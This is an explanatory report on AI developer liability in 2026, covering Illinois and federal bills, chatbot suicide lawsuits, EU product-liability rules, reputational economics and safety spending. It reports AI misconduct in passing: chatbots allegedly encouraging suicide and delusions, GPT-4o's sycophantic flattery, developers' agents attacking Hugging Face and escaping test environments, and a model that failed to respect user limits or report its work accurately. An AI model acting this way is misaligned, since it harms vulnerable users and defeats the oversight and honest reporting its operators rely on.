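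The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for a critical harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments at the time of release. It could skip both steps if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models under an agreement that met the bill's terms. The law would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

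The bill listed the subjects a protocol had to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could therefore have written a weak protocol, followed it, and escaped liability for a disaster caused by the developer's ordinary carelessness.

Suppose a disaster covered by the bill would cost a developer $200 million in lost business and $1.8 billion in damages. With the shield, the developer would bear only the lost business. If every $5 million spent on safety halves an initial 10% risk, the spending that minimizes the developer's expected costs falls from $24 million to $7.4 million, and the disaster becomes ten times as likely. Publishing and following a protocol might offset some of the added risk, depending on what the developer chose to put in it.

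The $1 billion threshold is also oddly placed. A careless developer could owe $900 million if its AI system committed a crime that did $900 million of damage, but nothing if the damage was $1.1 billion. Companies such as Google can easily pay for harms of a few billion dollars, so the shield would have removed liability in a range where it can work well. The shield would not have covered every large harm. For instance, a cyberattack that a person directed with a model's help seems to fall outside both categories.

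OpenAI backed SB 3444. It told CBS News (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*) that it would work with states on a consistent safety framework in the absence of federal action, and that it hoped their laws would inform a national one. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass.

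They were right about its chances. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The bill was still in committee in July, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

### The laws that did pass

Illinois passed a very different bill instead. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Like earlier laws in California and New York, it requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, but it also requires an annual independent audit. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies keep their own safety commitments, while the other states rely on the companies' reports. These audits should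 catch a developer that breaks its commitments, but may do little if the commitments are too weak.

According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law, which gives injured people no new right to sue.

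The revenue threshold spares small companies an expense they might struggle to afford. But it also exempts a start-up that has trained a dangerous model and sold very little, which is the kind of company that liability deters least.

SB 315 may still affect lawsuits indirectly. An audit showing that a developer ignored its own protocol could help an injured person prove negligence, and a favourable audit could help the developer's defence. If a legislature wants audits to carry more legal weight, it has to say so in the statute. California passed two laws of its own on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026.

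OpenAI seems to have moved towards this approach. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* described a possible change in the company's position in May, citing events in Illinois. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed using the framework that California, New York and Illinois now share as the basis for a national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism". Such a standard would give developers much of the consistency they want without the immunity in SB 3444.

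### Federal law

Congress could override all of this by passing a federal law that displaces state law, which is called pre-emption. President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but some were doing so anyway (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*). The federal government has had more success in Colorado, where the governor signed a reduced version of the state's AI law in May after federal litigation.

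Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a year of attempts to pass sweeping pre-emption and to delay a federal framework. In June, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a narrower deal in which Congress would protect children and victims of deepfakes and pre-empt some state AI laws. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker wants the states to create a national framework themselves because he thinks special interests have captured many politicians in Washington.

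For liability, the most important part of any federal bill will be which state laws it overrides. People could still sue a careless developer under ordinary accident law if the bill replaced only state AI statutes. But if it also blocked those lawsuits without setting federal safety rules, developers would not have to worry about regulators or courts.

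## What lawsuits over AI harms have cost developers and changed

Liability makes a company careful only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes, and AI developers had little reason to expect that before about 2024. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the American free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The best known concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, delusions or violence. None of the chatbot cases described below had reached a public verdict by late November 2026.

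### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Moody's, the credit-rating company, describes her suit as the first to allege bodily injury from talking to an AI chatbot. Garcia argued that the chatbot was a defective product, partly because it didn't check users' ages, and that the company had failed to warn people of the chatbot's dangers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

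The judge also refused to drop Google from the case. Google hadn't run the chatbot, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google, and the judge thought this could make Google liable, like the maker of a faulty part. This may be the most important part of the ruling for frontier developers, because many other companies build products on their models.

Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. They didn't publish the terms, including what the companies paid, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

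Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. They allege that OpenAI designed the product badly, failed to warn of its risks and was negligent. More families soon filed similar suits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, brought twelve of these cases together and paused them until one judge could take charge of them. OpenAI had supported this, and the Raines had opposed it.

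According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of those five, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding a suicide, a violation that would make negligence easier to prove. All eight plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's design made people depend on it, because it remembered intimate details, imitated human warmth and agreed too readily with its users. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed the basic legal questions as still unsettled in late May.

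One of the twelve cases involves a victim who wasn't using ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, and his sued separately in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that both suits could continue, without deciding whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

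Courts can act much faster when someone is still in danger. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered the company to keep it blocked, and her lawyer said this took less than one business day (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

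In October, lawyers filed three more suits against OpenAI over a 15-year-old's suicide and two adults' alleged psychosis (IT-Online, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

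### Suits by states and nonprofits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, made ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance (harm to the public at large). He also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). Shareholders would not bear the loss for damages Altman owed personally, so this could influence him more than a much larger claim against the company.

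On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for an injunction against OpenAI (WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026)). It would stop the company from training new models without independent oversight and bar minors from ChatGPT. His main evidence includes OpenAI's disclosures about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Altman's public support for slowing down. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes his claim that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

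Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, in breach of consumer protection law, and of creating a public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want to restrict its work on self-improving models unless it can ensure those models share human values. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many competitors lack, and that policy should cover the whole industry.

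On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the groups' claim that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Much of the groups' evidence is executives' own warnings about catastrophe.

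An injunction takes effect before a disaster, so it doesn't depend on the company being able to pay damages. But the judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is before any accident has happened, whereas Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages requires at least a small one. The judge would also have to decide what "aligned with human values" means in practice and how to check it. Requests for such injunctions seem much less likely to succeed than requests for an order to verify users' ages. They also give executives a reason to say less about the dangers in public, since plaintiffs are quoting their statements.

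### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, the plaintiffs could win by showing that ChatGPT was defective, without always having to prove that OpenAI was careless. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", and product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services.

The best precedent for OpenAI is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They had relied on the book in 1988 and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that the paper and print of a book are a product but the ideas in it aren't. FIRE argues that the same applies to what a chatbot writes, and adds that another court used similar reasoning to reject a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led to her son's suicide.

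The judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Moody's thinks she rejected the argument that a chatbot is a service, but an article for defence lawyers on Mondaq describes the question as still open.

This distinction could affect what developers build. If courts hold them responsible for missing age checks but not for what the model writes, they can protect themselves by adding age checks without changing the model. The plaintiffs' main complaint, that the model agrees with everybody, is harder to classify. This tendency comes from how the company trained the model, so it looks like a design defect, but it appears only in what the model writes.

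### Free speech

A 1996 federal law known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. In *Patterson v. Meta*, for example, a New York appeals court used it to reject claims that social media companies' recommendations had helped to radicalise a mass shooter. Moody's reports that AI companies have generally not relied on Section 230, probably because a chatbot writes its own answers.

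The First Amendment's protection of free speech gives developers a better defence. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge let the company assert its users' rights, but she wasn't ready to rule that the output was protected speech. The Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) worries that if developers have to pay whenever an answer leads to harm, they will make their chatbots refuse useful questions about medicine or household chemicals. Developers can't check each answer before a user sees it, as newspaper editors can check an article before printing it. This is a serious objection to holding developers liable for every false or harmful sentence. It has less force when a chatbot has encouraged a user's suicide over months of conversation, because such encouragement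 serves hardly any legitimate purpose.

FIRE also accepts that a system that acts in the world may not deserve the same protection as one that provides information. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, its developer will find it hard to argue that this was speech. That argument would be much easier to make for a chatbot that explained to a criminal how to do it.

Plaintiffs have already overcome both defences in a social media case. In 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June, the judge upheld the verdict because there was good evidence that Instagram's design had hurt her regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* calls the case an important but imperfect preview of AI lawsuits. Meta expects to win on appeal, and a win would also hurt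 plaintiffs suing AI companies.

### When the user does the harm

The plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot caused the harm, even though a person carried out the act. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with exceptions. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq expect companies to also point to earlier mental illness and other pressures on the user.

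A justified claim can fail under the usual standard of proof. Suppose that, among a group of vulnerable people, intense use of a chatbot raises the chance of suicide from 1% to 1.5%. The chatbot is responsible for a third of the suicides among the intense users. But in any single case it probably wasn't the cause, so on these figures alone every family would lose, and the developer would pay nothing.

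Families suing over chatbots have an advantage over most victims of AI misuse because the company stores the conversations. A jury can see what the chatbot wrote and when, and decide how much it contributed to the harm.

Juries can also divide the blame between developer and user, so a user's carelessness can reduce what the developer owes without excusing it. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash and the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road while using Tesla's Autopilot system, two-thirds responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla disputes the verdict.

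Lawsuits over crimes are harder for plaintiffs to win than lawsuits over carelessness. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the suspect used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that nobody should be held liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs rewrote several of the complaints, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to a 25 November report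 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Developers could learn more about their liability for catastrophes from these cases than from the suicide cases, because someone who makes a virus with a model's help is also a criminal using information it provided. If OpenAI wins because a user's crime relieves the company of responsibility, developers may expect to owe little for the misuse of their models, however much damage it does.

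### Europe's rules

The European Union has answered some of these questions by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless.

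The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes defectiveness or causation excessively difficult to prove, a victim may need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. A company can't reduce what it owes because somebody else also contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in its software, but it may owe less if the victim was partly at fault.

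The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, as long as the cap was at least 70 million euros. The new one drops that option, so a developer could lose more from a big accident.

The directive has considerable gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. If a faulty AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a hospital that loses its records has to sue under some other law. The directive also leaves out free software that people share non-commercially. Its preamble excludes information as such, which may bring back the mushroom problem, because a company could still argue that its software worked properly and merely produced bad information.

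A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of what is missing by helping people and companies who sue under national negligence laws. In some cases, a court would have presumed that a developer's carelessness caused what its system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for discrimination by an AI system, or for a company's financial losses, therefore still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

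### What companies have paid

| Company | Harm | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2026) | Harm to children on social media | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Anthropic (2025) | Copying pirated books | $1.5 billion |
| Tesla (2025) | A fatal crash involving Autopilot | $243 million (disputed verdict) |
| Character Technologies and Google (2026) | Suicide and other alleged harm to young chatbot users | Undisclosed |
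| Air Canada (2024) | A chatbot's wrong advice about a refund | About 800 Canadian dollars |

The largest known payment by a frontier developer over its AI business was Anthropic's settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, a case unrelated to safety. The settlement equaled more than a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, which was a little over $5 billion, but only about 0.16% of investors' valuation of the company by June 2026.

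Copyright cases can become expensive because American law sets damages for each work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and authors don't have to prove what they lost. The case against Anthropic covered roughly 480,000 works, so the company could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It agreed to pay about $3,000 a work. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was legal if the company had bought them, so the case gave developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on but little reason to change their models.

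Meta's settlement is a closer comparison, since it concerns harm to children. In August 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, Washington, D.C., and US territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to an article on Mondaq. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the figure at $18 billion. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, so the maximum is roughly one month's revenue. Florida and New Mexico refused to join, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

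The eight states' suits could cost OpenAI far more than the private ones because states can seek a penalty for each breach of consumer protection law, without proving how each child was hurt. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), their approach has already won $942 million from Meta. But 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and only nine had sued OpenAI by mid-October.

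Suppose instead that a hundred private cases against AI developers each ended in a payment of $10 million. The total would be $1 billion, which is less than Anthropic paid to settle the lawsuit over its use of books, but probably far more than it costs to build parental controls. So liability for individual injuries could well make that kind of safety work worth its cost, even if it hardly affects the companies' finances.

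In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. No developer is publicly known to have paid damages for a crime committed with a chatbot's help, or for exposing the public to a risk of catastrophe.

### What companies changed

The lawsuits prompted changes without reaching a verdict. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced new protections within days of the first big case against it.

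| Change | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|
| Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and stricter limits for minors (October 2024) | Garcia sued the same week |
| OpenAI launches parental controls (September 2025) | The Raines sued in August, and OpenAI announced its plans the same day |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) | More families sued, federal regulators opened an inquiry and California passed a chatbot law |
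| OpenAI introduces software that estimates a user's age (January 2026) | OpenAI had announced it on the day of a Senate hearing at which Matthew Raine testified |
| OpenAI agrees to new policies on working with the Canadian police (2026) | The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged a suspected mass shooter's account but not told the police |
| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Florida sued in June |

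Given the timing, it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have announced parental controls on 26 August 2025 without the Raines' suit. OpenAI had presumably worked on some of these ideas already, so the suit may only have sped them up. A suit over a child's death is also front-page news, and executives may have feared bad publicity or the reaction of politicians more than the damages.

Publicity can produce similar changes without a lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta announced tighter rules for teenagers about two weeks later and parental controls in October, although no family is known to have brought a comparable suit over its chatbots by then. The change in Canada also followed press coverage and pressure from officials, and British Columbia didn't sue OpenAI until September 2026.

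Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors probably cost its developer more than any other change, because it took the main product away from a group of users. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but a defendant would be unlikely to admit that a lawsuit had exposed a flaw in its product. By then, the pressures from lawsuits, the press and regulators were almost impossible to separate, because Garcia's suit had drawn attention to the problem, and she and other parents had gone on to campaign for new laws.

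Most of the changes limit who can use a chatbot or notify parents about its use, but OpenAI has also changed how its model responds. In October 2025, it reported that, in its own tests, an update developed with mental health experts had cut undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The optimists predict this sort of improvement, since victims could trace the harm to the company and the company knew how to reduce it.

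Legislators have since made some of the voluntary measures compulsory. In September 2026, California's governor signed "Adam's Law", presumably named after Adam Raine. It applies to companies that run companion chatbots, whether or not they have been sued. They must have a procedure for users who talk about harming themselves, tell parents when a child turns off the safety settings, and undergo independent child safety audits.

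## Whether customers, investors and reputation reward safety

Executives at OpenAI and Character.AI may have feared the publicity from lawsuits more than the damages. Economists studying other industries have used share prices to try to separate these two kinds of loss. When news of misconduct breaks, they measure how much further the company's shares fall than the rest of the market, then subtract what the company pays in fines, damages and repairs. Most of what remains is business investors expect the company to lose because people trust it less.

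In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly applied this method to companies accused of breaking American environmental law. The companies lost significant value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, so damage to their reputations explains little of the loss. If AI works the same way, harming outsiders will cost a developer roughly what courts and regulators make it pay, and public anger won't make up for weak laws.

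Companies that cheat the people they deal with do much worse. Karpoff and Lott found in a 1993 article on corporate fraud that lost reputation explained most of the fall in a company's value, and legal penalties only a small part. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, studied companies that misled investors about their accounts. Such a company lost $2.71 in reputation for every 36 cents it could expect to pay in legal penalties.

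In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms that regulators had punished. On average, a firm's value fell by almost nine times the fine, but only firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered this loss. If a firm had harmed third parties, its share price rose slightly, if anything.

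A good reputation is valuable because customers use a company's past behaviour to predict how it will treat them. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year by selling AI agents to banks. If an agent steals from one bank, the others will worry that they are next and may insist on paying 5% less, which would cost the developer $500 million a year. They have no such reason to pay less if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital.

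Harm to outsiders can make customers doubt an AI product, whereas an oil spill gives drivers no reason to doubt the quality of the petrol. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, for example, might well do the same inside a customer's network. So reputation could give developers a reason to prevent their systems from acting without permission, even when the first victims aren't customers. It gives them much less reason to stop a terrorist from misusing a model that works well for everyone else.

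Investors do react to accidents that mainly hurt workers and neighbours. In *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (2010), Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value within two days. Each casualty was associated with a loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of $1 billion. These losses include wrecked equipment and expected lawsuits, so they are consistent with the finding that polluters suffer little extra damage to their reputations. But they show that investors can penalize a company within days of an accident, while a court may take years. A 1.3% fall would cost a company worth $1.3 trillion about $17 billion, or eleven times what Anthropic paid authors for copying their books.

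### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything, including absurd business plans, and it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy. After a weekend of complaints and mockery, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

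OpenAI's customers helped to cause the model's sycophancy. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But the users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

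Myra Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in experiments with about 1,600 people, described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel with another person. A developer that follows ratings closely will therefore tend to make its model more sycophantic, unless something else stops it.

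Public complaints stopped OpenAI within days because the fault was easy to see and annoyed its own customers. The company could also restore the previous version at almost no cost. A model's ability to help somebody make a virus would not prompt similar complaints, since most users would never ask for that help.

Customers pushed in the opposite direction a few months later. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Many users said they missed the old model's warmth, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The families suing OpenAI blame GPT-4o's agreeableness for several deaths.

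### After the agent incidents

The companies faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Other developers then found that their agents had broken out of test environments. OpenAI described its first pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* covers what OpenAI did in September, after another agent reached the internet from a secure environment.

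| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from late September | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
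| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Delays like these can be expensive. If a new model would add $20 billion a year to a developer's revenue, releasing it two weeks late would lose about $770 million in sales, though the developer would also save the cost of serving those customers.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits the optimistic case well. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits users set, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. A bank would be unlikely to want an agent with those faults, so the cautious decision may also have been good business.

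The release of GPT-6 Astra in September is harder to explain this way. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits OpenAI for its costly summer pause, but adds that OpenAI released the model even though the people testing it had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Customers kept buying from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated to an annualised $50 billion after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Its growth had slowed, since the same figures imply that revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second.

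Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, mostly blames Anthropic's products for the slowdown. He argues that people disliked several Claude models that summer and that another model's data retention put customers off, while GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He doesn't mention the incidents as a reason. If he is right, customers cared more about how good the models were than about whose agents had escaped.

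But nobody can tell from these figures how the incidents affected sales. Both companies might have grown faster without them. OpenAI launched a major model and cut some prices in the same months. Its revenue figure comes from unnamed sources describing what it told investors while raising money, and is an annualised rate, which isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's quarterly total. For the same reasons, nobody can credit the pauses with the growth. A better test would be whether customers who learned about an incident spent less afterwards than similar customers who didn't.

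Customers also had few safer companies to switch to, because Google and Meta disclosed incidents too. Damage to its reputation puts much more pressure on a company when it is the only one that has misbehaved. A bank that distrusted OpenAI's agents could stop using AI agents altogether, but it would lose any benefit it got from them.

Large customers could still demand more safety if they wanted it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, or some $8 billion, in the first nine months of the year. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, which makes it somewhat more telling that no exodus is visible in the revenue.

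### What developers spend on safety

If customers and investors rewarded safety more as models improved, developers' safety spending should rise with capability. Developers publish very little that would show whether it does. The best figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%.

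The week ran from 13 to 20 July. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic counted projects that served safety and capability equally as capability, so it considers both figures conservative. For example, an improved form of human feedback that made Claude equally more useful and less harmful would not have counted towards the 6%.

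Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Ten people studying how a model deceives its users may need far less computing power than ten equally paid people training the next model. The 6% could therefore understate safety's share of Anthropic's money and staff. It would overstate that share if Anthropic's researchers classified their own projects generously, which outsiders can't yet check.

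There is no agreed definition that would settle such doubts. In November, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, but for a different purpose, limiting the computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, because a company facing a limit has a reason to relabel its projects. Companies would have the same reason to relabel projects if customers or regulators began to reward a high safety percentage.

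No other frontier developer seems to have published a comparable measurement. The closest thing is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible, which OpenAI had by then dissolved, had never received close to that much. Even a company that kept such a promise could end up devoting a small share of its computing power to safety. If its total grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

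No published series shows whether the share rises or falls as models become more capable, and one week of data can't show a trend. Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly. The July figure should be a useful baseline because the sample week came before Anthropic disclosed its own agents' break-ins and announced its pauses. A much higher share in 2027 would suggest that the incidents had changed Anthropic's priorities.

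However, safety's share could fall even if the optimists are right. If research computing quadrupled while safety's share fell from 6% to 3%, the amount used for safety would still double. In the simple model of a company minimising its costs, safety spending grows more slowly than the stakes, so even a company responding perfectly to its incentives might devote a shrinking share of its budget to safety. Judging whether the amount was adequate would also require knowing how much risk it removed.

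### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share sale. American law requires a prospectus to describe anything that might seriously hurt investors, so it is an unusually direct source on how safety looks financially.

A September draft reviewed by Reuters called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, without saying how much safety received. The draft also said that new models increase usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves frequent, overlapping releases. An investor reading this would conclude that delaying a release for safety clearly sacrifices revenue for an uncertain return.

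Neglecting safety is also expensive. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it might discover a model's abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

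This shared reputation weakens each company's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose an accident would cost five developers $100 billion, split equally. The one that causes it loses $20 billion, so it has reason to consider only a fifth of the damage to the industry, which doesn't include any harm to the public. Each developer also has a good reason to support rules that would make the other four more careful.

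Anthropic's spending commitments make slowing down more expensive. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion in deals for chips and data centres, many of which Anthropic can't cancel. Spread evenly over ten years, that is nearly $1 billion a week. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of it, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But the company needs rapid growth to pay for these deals, and that growth depends on new models.

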